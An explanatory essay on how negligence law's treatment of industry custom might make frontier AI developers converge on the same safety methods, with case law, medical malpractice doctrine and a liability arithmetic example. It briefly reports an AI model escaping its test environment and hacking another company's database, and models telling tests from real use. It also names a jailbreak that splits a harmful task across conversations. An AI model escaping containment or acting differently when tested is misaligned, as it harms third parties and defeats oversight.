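# Legal Defensibility and the Convergence of Safety Practices Across AI Developers

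## What is the worry about law and identical safety methods?

When an AI system injures someone, that person can sue the company that built it. The company will usually defend itself by trying to show that it took reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible firm would have taken in the same circumstances. A convenient way to do this is to show that competitors take the same precautions. Legal defensibility is how well a company could justify its conduct to a court after an accident. The worry is that pursuing defensibility draws the leading AI companies toward the same safety methods, so that they all share any flaw in those methods.

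The companies in question are the frontier developers, the handful of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Set out in full, the argument is a chain of five claims:

1. Courts look to custom, the precautions that most members of an industry in fact take, when they judge whether a company was careful enough.
2. A developer therefore gains by doing what other developers do, even where it suspects that something else would work better.
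3. The developers' safety methods converge, which is to say that the differences between them shrink over time.
4. The shared methods have shared weaknesses.
5. So the developers fail together, and the results are worse than if their methods had differed.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. Developers might converge for reasons that have nothing to do with courts. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) describes the machine learning techniques in commercial use as already fairly homogeneous, and the community of people who build with them as small. If that is why developers converge, they may well fail together, but changing liability law would do little about it. Or the methods might share a weakness that attackers find in one company's model first, which would give the other companies time to repair theirs. The claims therefore need to be tested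 one at a time, in order, and with different kinds of evidence. Court decisions show how judges treat custom, but testing whether that treatment makes people conform requires evidence about behaviour. Doctors and engineers have been subject to that treatment for much longer than AI companies have.

### Negligence and the place of custom

Tort law provides remedies when one party wrongfully harms another. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a patient who can sue for money after a surgeon amputates the wrong leg. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed most of it case by case. Its purposes are to compensate injured people, deter carelessness, and occasionally punish wrongdoers.

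The tort that matters most for AI is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The main alternative is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it took reasonable care. Some scholars want strict liability for AI, and it would greatly weaken the five-claim argument, because a company could not defend itself by showing that it took the same care as its competitors. But van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts are reluctant to add to the short list of abnormally dangerous activities that carry strict liability, such as storing explosives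 in populated areas. A partly strict set of rules would apply if AI models counted as products, but most states have not settled whether they do.

A plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove four elements of negligence, each as more likely than not:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and companies generally owe one to anybody whom their activities foreseeably put at risk.
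- **Breach.** The defendant took less care than the duty required.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between the two is not too remote or unforeseeable.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that courts recognise, typically bodily injury or damage to property.

The duty and damage requirements rule out more negligence claims over AI than a newcomer might expect. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent and the agent defrauds a customer. Ramakrishnan thinks the customer has no negligence claim against the developer under current law, because courts recognise a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

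Industry custom bears on whether a developer breached its duty of care, which a jury ordinarily decides. A Lumen Learning textbook explains that judges can seldom settle breach as a point of law because circumstances vary and somebody has to weigh them, even for conduct that is usually negligent, such as driving through a red light. Jurors can draw on their own experience to judge a driver, but they have no experience of training an AI model. Lawyers on both sides will therefore offer them a comparison, and the nearest one is what other developers do.

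Under the evidence rule, whether a company followed industry custom is evidence of whether it took reasonable care, but doesn't settle the question. Choi describes a historical shift from judging people by ordinary care, which is how people usually behave, to judging them by reasonable care, which is how they should behave. A company can therefore follow industry custom exactly and still lose if the whole industry's precautions are inadequate. American lawyers associate this principle with *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats that sailed without radios. Courts have traditionally judged doctors and some other professionals by the professional rule, under which custom itself defines the care they owe. Choi thinks that rule may suit AI developers better, partly because it protects a minority school of thought that other practitioners reject.

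Even under the evidence rule, a developer that omits a common safety technique is in more legal danger than one that ignores a promising new one. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts treat a failure to follow safety-related customs and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. Choi adds that a developer could not excuse itself by claiming not to know about a commonly used technique, but nobody would expect it to have adopted cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

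Custom among AI developers is still forming. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) finds industry standards emerging around attack testing, risk analysis and outside audits, and suggests that companies could cite their compliance as a defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when frontier developers publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that reasonable care requires those standards. This could help or hurt a developer, since it helps set the standard but then has to meet it.

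In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues found little or no case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. In an article two years later, Ramakrishnan lists a first batch of lawsuits, several of them over suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged, and notes that the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five of them. One hypothetical accident in the 2024 article involved a computer worm that escaped from a developer's test environment. Ramakrishnan reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked another company's online database.

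### What developers do to make a model safe

A developer first trains a model on a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, until the model predicts well what comes next in a passage. The model is then still erratic and follows instructions poorly. The usual next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate samples of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict those ratings, then adjusts the main model so that its answers score highly. In a variant, another AI system rates the answers according to written principles. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call human feedback a default ingredient in making language models. They also point out that it depends on the raters recognising good behaviour and the second model representing their judgements faithfully.

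Users can often get around this training with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks the model into doing what it would normally refuse. Developers respond with adversarial training, collecting successful jailbreaks and training the model to resist them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as almost universal among the most advanced models, and as an unending contest, because engineers need examples of a failure before they can train against it. One crowd-sourcing effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

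Before release, developers also test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. Ramakrishnan cites OpenAI's report in June 2026 that one of its models could now meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers, some from outside the company, act as attackers. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that does such testing, had found vulnerabilities in every system it had examined.

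While people use the model, separate programs called filters scan what they type and what the model produces, and block what looks harmful. Developers also watch accounts for suspicious patterns and can suspend them. These protections require the developer to keep control of the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, anyone can run a copy without the filters.

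A safety framework combines these measures in a published policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Its central element is a conditional promise. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices build and use a chemical or biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

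Each of these measures is imperfect, so developers layer them, hoping that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai warn that layering helps only to the extent that the layers fail under different conditions. The worry about identical safety methods extends their reasoning from the layers within a single system to the companies within the industry.

### Level, procedure and method

Discussions of "common standards" tend to blur three things that can be uniform across an industry. The first is the level of care, such as how many hours of red-teaming a company pays for, how high a rate of successful jailbreaks it tolerates, and how long it will delay a release. The second is procedure, meaning the steps a company goes through and the documents it leaves behind, such as capability tests, published frameworks and audits. The third is the technical method, meaning the techniques that keep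 the model from doing harm and the conditions that must hold for them to work.

Two developers can match in level and procedure but use completely different methods. Both might spend the same amount, hire the same red-teamers and publish the same thresholds, while one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and the other removes hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Refusal training fails when someone finds a way to disguise the request, while data removal fails when the filtering misses something or the user supplies the missing knowledge.

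The five-claim argument is mainly about method. Few people would object to a uniformly high level of care, which is close to what negligence law is meant to produce. Uniform procedure makes companies easier to compare, but if they all rely on one test, they will all miss any danger that the test misses. This is a current concern, since Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier. Procedure can also shape method, because engineers will favour whichever technique gets a model through the standard test.

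But the emerging customs that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* names are all procedures, so a court could insist on every one of them and still leave developers free to choose how they make their models safe. For the law to narrow methods too, either custom would have to settle on particular techniques, or lawyers would have to persuade courts that a developer using an unusual technique had failed to take a precaution. Choi gives some reason to doubt that custom will settle. Long efforts to define reasonable practice in ordinary software development ended in rival factions, with little evidence that any one approach was safer. However, the AI field is smaller and its techniques are more alike, which Choi counts in favour of consensus.

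### Two developers, one accident

A hypothetical case shows how an unusual method could come to look like a missing precaution. Two developers, Alder and Birch, release models of similar ability in the same month, after spending the same amount on safety, running the same capability tests and hiring the same outside red team. Alder uses the common methods. It trains its model with human feedback to refuse requests for malicious code, and it filters each message in and out. Birch has removed most material on attacking industrial equipment from its training data. Instead of filtering messages, it looks for suspicious patterns in each customer's activity over several weeks.

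An attacker uses both models to write programs that disable the pumps of two water companies, and two neighbourhoods flood. The attacker breaks the harmful task into innocent-looking questions and asks them in separate conversations, a known jailbreak listed by Bengio and colleagues. With Birch's model, the attacker also has to paste in technical manuals that the model has never seen, and finishes the job in two days, before the monitoring detects a pattern.

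Both developers would probably begin by blaming the attacker, which is a weaker defence than it sounds. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts tend to accept a third party's misuse as an excuse only where it was unforeseeable, and frontier developers have spent years warning the public about misuse. The rest of this example assumes that both cases go to a jury.

The residents' lawyer would ask Alder how many hours the red team worked, whether anyone had reported the trick of splitting up a task, what Alder did about it, and whether the filters were running that week. These questions are about how much Alder did and what procedures it followed. If Alder's records are in order, its expert can testify that every major competitor protects its models the same way, and the residents would have to argue that the entire industry was careless.

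Birch would instead be asked why it did not filter messages when every other leading developer does, what filters would have cost, and who outside the company had shown that its approach was as good. Birch may have excellent answers, but most of the evidence for them will come from its own engineers. A juror can understand the absence of a filter from one sentence, while an expert witness might need most of a day to explain the statistical case for watching accounts over weeks.

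Birch has a strong reply on causation. The residents have to show that the flood would not have happened if Birch had used filters, but Alder's model was used in a flood even though Alder had filters. If questions split across conversations get past any filter that examines one message at a time, then leaving the filter out made no difference, and the claim fails even if the jury thinks Birch was careless. But if the attacker had used only Birch's model, Birch would have needed some other way to show how a safeguard it never built would have performed.

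## How far do courts defer to industry custom?

Outside medicine and a few other professions, American courts follow the evidence rule and do not defer to industry custom. The first of the argument's five claims, that courts look to custom, is therefore true only in a weak form. Alder could not win its case just by proving that all its competitors protect their models the same way.

How much it helps a defendant to prove that it followed industry custom depends on who the defendant is, the kind of claim and which state's law applies. In some states, a doctor who follows custom has a complete defence. In Pennsylvania, a manufacturer facing a strict liability claim over a product's design cannot tell the jury that it met the industry's standards.

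### The tugs without radios

The leading case arose from a storm off New Jersey. On March 7, 1928, two tugs, the *T. J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, left Hampton Roads in Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only port of refuge before New York, in fair weather around midnight on March 8. A gale caught them near Atlantic City the next day. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both sank on March 10, after the tugs had taken off the crews.

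Four other tugs had set out north the same afternoon, each with three loaded barges, and all four had sheltered at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, the trial judge, Coxe, concluded that radio weather reports had led the tugs to take shelter. The government broadcast forecasts twice a day from Arlington, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* received none of them. Their only radios belonged to the captains and barely worked, and the one on the *Montrose* was home-made. Its captain admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast.

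No statute required tugs to carry radios, so Coxe looked to custom. A captain testifying for the tugs' owner said that 90 per cent of coastal tugs had them. Coxe found the practice almost universal and concluded that the owner therefore had a duty to supply working radios.

The owner appealed and lost again, but for a different reason. Writing for the appeals court in *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) said the industry had no general custom of equipping its tugs with radios, in a passage that Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper* excerpts for economics students. Only one company supplied radios, and the others left it to their crews. But a suitable set cost little, was reasonably reliable and greatly protected the barges. Hand wrote that common practice usually matches reasonable care, but an entire trade may have fallen behind, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard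 will not excuse their omission."

Lawyers usually cite *The T.J. Hooper* for Judge Learned Hand's remark that even universal disregard of some precautions will not excuse their omission. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) even describes the tug industry's custom as going without radios. But Hand wrote that "there was no custom at all", since some tugs had radios and others did not. He reasoned that in a divided industry, a court could at least say that the firms with the device were right and the others "too slack." His remark about universal disregard went further than the case required. The narrower holding may worry a company more, because a precaution that few competitors have adopted can become the standard of care for the whole industry if it is cheap and works.

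The two opinions also show how much a finding of custom depends on how the court describes the practice. Coxe counted every radio aboard a tug and found near-unanimity, while Hand counted only those that owners supplied and found that only one company did so. On new technologies, Hurwitz and Lu add that custom deserves weight largely because it reflects what an industry has learned from experience, and a custom only a few years old reflects very little experience.

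### Following custom and departing from it

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes Restatements, which summarise judge-made law. Courts often follow them but do not have to. Under Section 13 of the Institute's Restatement on physical harm, as worded in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, a chapter of an online casebook, following custom is evidence of care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence." Departing from custom in a way that increases the risk is evidence of negligence but does not require a jury to find negligence.

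The words about increased risk matter to anyone with an unusual safety method. If Birch's long-term monitoring protects the public as well as message filters do, its departure from custom does not count against it. But jurors would have to decide whether the monitoring is that protective, and the experts would disagree.

Breaking a safety law has a much harsher effect than departing from industry custom. *What Does Law Have to Do With It* (Kritchevsky, 2018) gives the example of a child who drowns in a hotel's unfenced pool. If a statute required the fence, most states treat the hotel as automatically negligent under a doctrine called negligence per se, and the jury decides only whether the hotel broke the law and whether that caused the death. *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010) limits the doctrine to unexcused violations of statutes designed to protect that class of victim from that type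 of accident. If only industry custom called for a fence, the jury weighs the custom with the other evidence.

Kritchevsky doubts that anyone has justified treating custom differently from statutes, since an industry's experts may understand a danger better than legislators do. Early courts did not observe the difference. The phrase "negligence per se" first appeared in an 1841 Pennsylvania case about a ship that anchored in a busy river at night without the customary lights, which no statute required.

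The standard modern example of departure from custom is a New York case about a glass bathtub door. In July 1976 the door shattered as a tenant, Vincent Trimarco, slid it open, and it cut him severely. The door was ordinary glass, which looks the same as safety glass. Trimarco's expert testified that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathrooms since the early 1950s. The landlords' managing agent agreed that since at least 1965, landlords who installed shower glass had customarily chosen plastic or safety glass. The jury assessed the damages at $400,000 and reduced them by 40 per cent for Trimarco's own carelessness.

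In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant sued his landlords after a glass shower door shattered and injured him. An intermediate court dismissed the claim, reasoning that the landlords had no duty to replace an old door unless somebody had warned them of the danger. The New York Court of Appeals disagreed. It held that proof that a defendant ignored a customary safety practice, and so caused the accident, can be enough for a jury to find negligence, though the jury does not have to. The landlords could still argue that the custom covered only new glass. The court did not reinstate Trimarco's verdict, because the trial judge had let the jury hear about a safety-glass statute that did not apply to existing doors. It sent the case back for a new trial.

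In negligence cases against suppliers of products, New Mexico judges give jurors a model instruction, NMOneSource's *Ordinary care; evidence*. They tell jurors that customary practice is evidence of ordinary care, but that ordinary care determines what ought to be done, "whether it is usually complied with or not." Meeting industry or government standards is also evidence of care, "but it is not conclusive." The instruction does not specify how much weight jurors should give this evidence.

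### Why doctors got a different rule

Doctors have long had more protection, because the traditional rule for professionals bars a jury from deciding that their custom is itself careless. Pearson, in *The Role of Custom in Medical Malpractice Cases*, called this rule "well-nigh universal" in the United States. Some courts still apply it, and in 2017 Wisconsin's Supreme Court affirmed a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective."

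The Wisconsin example comes from Peters (2024), *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*. Peters, a law professor who advised the drafters of the Institute's new medical Restatement, points out that the rule is newer than many people assume. At the beginning of the twentieth century, American doctors were held to the same standard as everyone else. As their social standing rose, they gained the power to set their own standard of care, immunity from price-fixing law, and protection against corporate competitors.

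Courts and scholars have offered two main reasons for letting doctors set their own standard of care. One is that lay jurors aren't qualified to condemn a treatment that most doctors use. The other is that courts can trust doctors to put patients' interests ahead of their own income when they adopt a practice. Arizona's Supreme Court relied on this second reason in 1985 to distinguish doctors from automotive engineers, who may not set their own standard.

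AI developers look more like the engineers. They compete fiercely, so a court would have little reason to presume that their customs put the public first. Hurwitz and Lu add that the professional rule mostly covers self-regulating professions, whose members can lose their licences, while computer scientists don't need one. These points seriously weaken Choi's suggestion that the rule may suit AI developers, though jurors are surely no better equipped to judge the training of a model than to judge an operation. Courts have sometimes disagreed about other borderline defendants, such as blood banks.

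### *Helling* and the retreat from the professional rule

The famous exception to the professional rule is *Helling v. Carey*, which Washington's Supreme Court decided in 1974. Barbara Helling's ophthalmologists had for years attributed her eye trouble to her contact lenses. When they finally tested her eye pressure, she was 32 and had lost much of her sight to glaucoma. Ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people in that age group has the disease. The court held the doctors negligent even though they had followed this custom, because the test was simple, cheap and harmless. The judges quoted Hand's statement that some precautions are so imperative that even their universal disregard does not excuse omitting them.

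The reasoning in *Helling* also shows why people hesitate to let courts overrule doctors. The judges considered the price of one test but not the cost of following up false alarms among the thousands of healthy people doctors would have to test to find one patient like Helling. Washington's legislature tried to restore the older standard in 1975. The court later read the new statute as leaving the *Helling* rule in place, because it referred to the skill other doctors possessed rather than to what they practised.

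*Helling* remained unusual in condemning a custom outright, but many states have dropped the rule that custom binds the jury. By 2000, Peters counted twelve jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more that had endorsed a reasonable-physician test, together roughly 40 per cent of the states. That test asks what a reasonable doctor would have done rather than what doctors usually do. Wyoming's Supreme Court had reasoned in 1981 that a doctor's negligence is no better because other doctors are negligent in the same way.

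Trial courts have also moved further from custom than the formal rule suggests. Peters cites a 2023 collection of model jury instructions from fifty states, most of which now use a reasonable-physician standard or something close to it, even where the appeals courts still refer to custom. In states that nominally keep the professional rule, judges often let experts testify that the treatment was "acceptable" without asking how many doctors use it. The experts seldom know, and finding out might take a national survey.

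In 2024 the American Law Institute completed its Restatement on medical malpractice, which abandons the professional rule. Section 5 defines the standard as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances. A patient can now challenge a common practice if doctors themselves would not call it competent. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, a casebook supplement, labels this a "reasonable physician" concept, but Peters explains that the drafters deliberately avoided that phrase. He thinks they feared that jurors would take it as permission to invent medical norms.

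The drafters fought hardest over how much weight custom should keep. An early draft treated it as "presumptively establishing the standard of care." Peters expected defence lawyers to object that the Restatement was abandoning custom, but the objections came from the plaintiffs' side, who thought it gave custom far too much weight. The drafters removed the presumption, and under a January 2024 compromise the comments describe prevailing practice as usually competent and often a useful benchmark.

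In *Customary Corruption*, Satz and Vertinsky (2025) hand-coded court decisions and statutes and found that custom still plays a critical, and in many cases determinative, role in establishing doctors' liability in most states. This finding is hard to reconcile with Peters's claim that nearly half the states have abandoned the custom-based standard as a matter of law and many others ignore it in practice.

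The disagreement is partly about what to count. Peters counts a state as having left the professional rule once custom no longer binds the jury, while Satz and Vertinsky look at the part custom plays in establishing liability. Both could be right about a state where the judge instructs the jury on reasonable care but the expert witnesses talk mostly about what other doctors do. Each side's account also suits what it proposes. Peters supports section 5 and wants it to look like a modest step. Satz and Vertinsky want courts to stop treating custom as decisive when doctors prescribe drugs, because drug companies influence what doctors customarily prescribe. Their case is stronger if courts still defer to custom.

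Peters concedes that a precise count is virtually impossible because many states use confusing or conflicting language. His main tally is also a quarter of a century old, so the newer survey is the better guide to current cases. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), an article for doctors in the journal JAMA, warns that many courts will keep relying significantly on prevailing practice. Jurors may also defer to doctors without being instructed to. According to Peters, doctors win about half of the jury trials that independent medical experts think the patient should have won. The professional rule seems to be losing formal support faster than custom is losing influence.

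English law has kept more deference to professional custom. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. That body need not be a majority, and English courts apply the same test to other professions. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a judge may reject expert opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, but expected this to happen rarely.

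### Products and industry standards

A company can also face a product liability claim, which in principle concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct. In a design-defect case, the injured person typically tries to show that the product's risks outweighed its usefulness or that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury. Competitors' practices are at least indirectly relevant, because a design that another company already sells is feasible.

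Under Section 4 of the Institute's products Restatement, which Hurwitz and Lu quote, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Compliance counts in the manufacturer's favour but does not prevent a finding of defect. The section does not mention industry custom, and states disagree about whether juries should hear evidence of custom at all.

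In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (2023), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that evidence of compliance with industry and government standards is inadmissible in design-defect cases that weigh a product's risks against its usefulness. A man had fallen through a mobile scaffold, and the manufacturer wanted to show that the scaffold met such standards. The court reasoned that compliance proves nothing about the product itself. Instead, it draws the jury's attention to the manufacturer's conduct and to whether a standards body would have approved the product, which are questions for a negligence case.

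California takes a middle course. Its Supreme Court held in *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) that a jury may hear about industry custom for limited purposes, such as judging whether an alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost, but not as proof that the manufacturer was careful. Other courts admit evidence of compliance with custom more freely and let the jury weigh it. If courts treat AI models as products, evidence that every developer uses message filters might therefore be central to one trial and barred from another.

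### Compliance with regulation, and pre-emption

Where following industry custom does not protect a company from liability, meeting government standards ordinarily does not guarantee protection either. Hurwitz and Lu describe statutory standards in negligence law as a minimum. Breaking one can establish negligence, while obeying it is only evidence of care. Legislatures can give compliance more weight. Texas law presumes that a carmaker is not liable if the vehicle met the applicable federal safety standards, but the injured person can rebut the presumption by showing that a standard was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan went further with a statute that protected manufacturers of federally approved medicines almost completely, which the legislature voted to repeal in 2023.

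Pre-emption is a stronger protection, under which federal law displaces a state-law claim altogether, and Congress can write it into a statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst during his heart procedure. The Supreme Court rejected his claims because Congress had barred states from adding requirements for devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved through its most rigorous review.

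Courts can also infer pre-emption where a claim would frustrate a federal purpose. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver argued that her 1987 car should have had an airbag. The federal standard at the time let manufacturers choose among several restraint devices, and the Supreme Court found that regulators had deliberately sought a mix. A verdict requiring airbags in every such car would have defeated that plan. In this rare case, federal law protected variety in safety methods from a jury that might have imposed a single one.

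Detailed regulation alone does not block lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician who lost part of an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug sued the drug's maker. The FDA had approved the warning label, but the company could have strengthened it without breaking federal law, so her claim went ahead. Hurwitz and Lu conclude that AI standards are unlikely to block lawsuits unless Congress or a regulator clearly gives them that effect.

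### What courts did in 107 cases

To see how judges handle standards, Hurwitz and Lu searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability," along with the names of standards bodies. They read the results and kept 107 cases in which a court had substantively discussed an industry standard. Their study covers more than custom, including the written specifications of engineering bodies, companies' internal policies and government rules.

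Courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, and failure to comply rarely establishes liability by itself. In one Georgia case, the court let jurors consider an international engineering standard as "one of the factors," but would not tell them that violating it was automatically a breach. A Wisconsin court gave little weight to a standard that its drafters had offered for "voluntary use," and noted evidence about who had sat on the committee that wrote it. A standard's publication date also matters. A Mississippi court refused to treat a standard published in 1975 as proof of what the industry knew in 1974, but a federal appeals court accepted a later standard as evidence that a safer design had been feasible.

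Compliance protects defendants more reliably against punitive damages, which courts award to punish conscious disregard of safety. Courts in the sample generally rejected punitive damages where the defendant had met the applicable standards. The injured person can still recover ordinary damages.

Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their survey is not comprehensive, covers only reported decisions and is too small for statistical analysis. After preparing case summaries and outlines, they had ChatGPT look for further patterns and write the first draft, which they then revised. One prompt asked it to find a citation to a case that did not exist. The survey's broad finding does not depend much on this process, since it matches section 13, section 4 and most of the case law above, but claims about how often courts do something deserve more caution.

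The sample is also limited because many of the decisions concern whether a judge should admit an expert or a document, so they show what jurors may hear but little about what persuades them. It also leaves out disputes that companies settle because they fear how the evidence will look.

The table ranks the regimes by the weight they give to custom, from most to least. It omits regulatory defences and pre-emption, which depend on government rules.

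| Regime | Where it applies | Effect of following custom | Effect of departing from custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional rule | Doctors in some American states, and some other professions | Complete defence | Usually a breach |
| *Bolam*, as limited by *Bolitho* | Professionals in England | Defence if a responsible body of opinion supports the practice and its reasoning is logical | No breach if another responsible body supports the unusual practice |
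| Section 5 of the medical Restatement | States that adopt it | Strong evidence, but peers must regard the practice as competent | Evidence of breach, which the doctor can answer by showing that peers regard the care as competent |
| Reasonable-physician test | Twenty-one jurisdictions by 2000, on Peters's count | Evidence of care, which expert testimony can outweigh | Evidence of breach |
| Evidence rule (section 13) | Most other negligence defendants | Evidence of care | Evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk |
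| Limited use in design-defect claims | California | Relevant to the feasibility and cost of alternatives, but no proof of care | Relevant on the same limited points |
| Exclusion in design-defect claims | Pennsylvania | Inadmissible as proof that the product is safe | Not the test, since the claim turns on the product's own risks and usefulness |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | A short list of activities | No defence | No need to prove it |

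## Why might firms conform even when custom is not a full defence?

A company can gain by following custom even where custom is not a complete defence, as long as juries find against it less often than against a rival that did something unusual. Parchomovsky and Stein (2008), in *Torts and Innovation*, describe this effect as a tax on innovators and a subsidy for firms that stick to conventional methods.

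Parchomovsky and Stein give the example of Jane, a doctor who invents a new way to stabilise the heads of patients who have hurt their backs in car accidents. The customary treatment injures 5 per cent of patients, and Jane's injures 2 per cent at the same cost. But a doctor who uses the customary treatment may defeat every lawsuit, while one who adopts Jane's method may have to compensate every patient it injures. They expect many people in Jane's position to give up on inventing.

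They also expect the law to change what people invent. A firm faces little liability risk from an invention until the invention is on the market, so some good ideas would be researched and patented but never used. Inventors would prefer small improvements to conventional technology over departures from it, though a very large improvement would probably still reach the market. If the same pattern holds in AI, a developer could publish research on an unusual safety method for years without using it in a product, and the research literature would look more varied than the safeguards in use.

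Their legal premise is too strong for most American negligence cases. They write that courts presume negligence when a defendant departs from its industry's safety customs, but under section 13 of the Restatement a departure is only evidence of negligence, and only if it increased the risk. But their conclusion requires only that firms that depart from custom can expect sufficiently worse verdicts than firms that conform.

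### When the safer method costs more

Suppose an accident does 100 units of monetary harm, and a developer can choose between two safety methods that cost the same to run. The common method has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing and causing the accident, and a new method has a 0.8 per cent chance. If the accident happens, the chance that a jury finds the developer negligent is 20 per cent with the common method and 60 per cent with the new one. These figures are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

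The developer's expected liability is the harm multiplied by the failure rate and by the chance of a negligence finding:

- Common method: 100 × 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.20
- New method: 100 × 0.008 × 0.60 = 0.48

The new method prevents a fifth of the accidents but more than doubles what the developer can expect to pay. In general, a new method lowers expected liability only if its failure rate times its chance of a negligence finding is smaller than the same product for the common method. Here, the break-even failure rate is 0.01 × 0.20 ÷ 0.60, or one third of 1 per cent. A developer that cared only about damages would therefore choose the new method only if it failed less than a third as often as the common one.

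Developers also lose customers and reputation after an accident, whatever the jury decides, which gives them a reason to choose the safer method. In this example, those losses would have to exceed 140 per accident, more than the harm itself, to offset the extra liability.

The gap between 20 and 60 per cent is a guess, but an experiment gives some idea of its realistic size. Prentice and Koehler (2003), in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave 211 students the written facts of a lawsuit over a cancer patient's death. The doctor had chosen a conventional treatment in some versions and an unconventional one in others. In every version, three credible experts testified that the other treatment would have saved her. The students deliberated in small juries for up to twenty minutes. Juries found for the patient's family in 76 per cent of the unconventional cases and 50 per cent of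 the conventional ones. Whether the doctor had switched her treatment or left it alone made no significant difference.

The students read a summary instead of sitting through a trial, and their instructions, which resembled those in real malpractice cases, may have steered them towards custom. But the researchers found a similar pattern in a second experiment, where participants blamed a stockbroker more for losses on nontraditional investments than for equal losses on traditional ones. When the example uses the malpractice juries' verdicts, the safer method still costs more. The table also includes the two extreme legal rules for comparison.

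| Chance of liability after an accident (common method, new method) | Expected liability, common method | Expected liability, new method | Break-even failure rate for the new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed figures: 20%, 60% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.33% |
| Prentice and Koehler's juries: 50%, 76% | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.66% |
| Custom as a complete defence: 0%, 60% | 0 | 0.48 | None above zero |
| Strict liability: 100%, 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1% |

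### Not knowing where the court will draw the line

The example assumes that a developer knows its odds, but in practice it has to choose its precautions years before a court decides what reasonable care required. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, analyses how this uncertainty affects a profit-maximising firm.

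Uncertainty pulls the firm in two directions. A careless firm might get away with it, so it discounts the harm it does. But a firm that takes a little more care also lowers the chance of losing in court, and if losing means paying for the entire harm, even a small reduction in that chance is worth a lot. Calfee and Craswell let x stand for how risky the firm's behaviour is, and x* for the level that is best for society as a whole. L(x) is the expected harm, and F(x) is the probability that a court will find that level of risk unacceptable. At x*, the firm's gain from taking slightly more risk is

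[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the probability of liability rise with x. The first part is the temptation to be careless, and the second is the value of staying further from the line. If the second part is larger, the firm takes more care than it should. That can happen even when courts are equally likely to err towards strictness and leniency.

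Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, an encyclopedia article on this research, concludes that firms generally take excessive care unless the views of judges and juries vary widely. Schwartz also warns that the research has limited practical use, because nobody has good evidence on how often courts err or how firms respond.

In this model a firm can only take more or less care, but a developer trying to avoid legal trouble can also copy its competitors. It can better predict how courts will treat a method they already know, and copying may be cheaper than adding precautions. Baker and Raskolnikov observe in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules as long as the rules are clear. Following custom offers a similar trade-off. Defensive conformity here means following common practice because it is easier to defend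 in court, whether or not it is the best practice.

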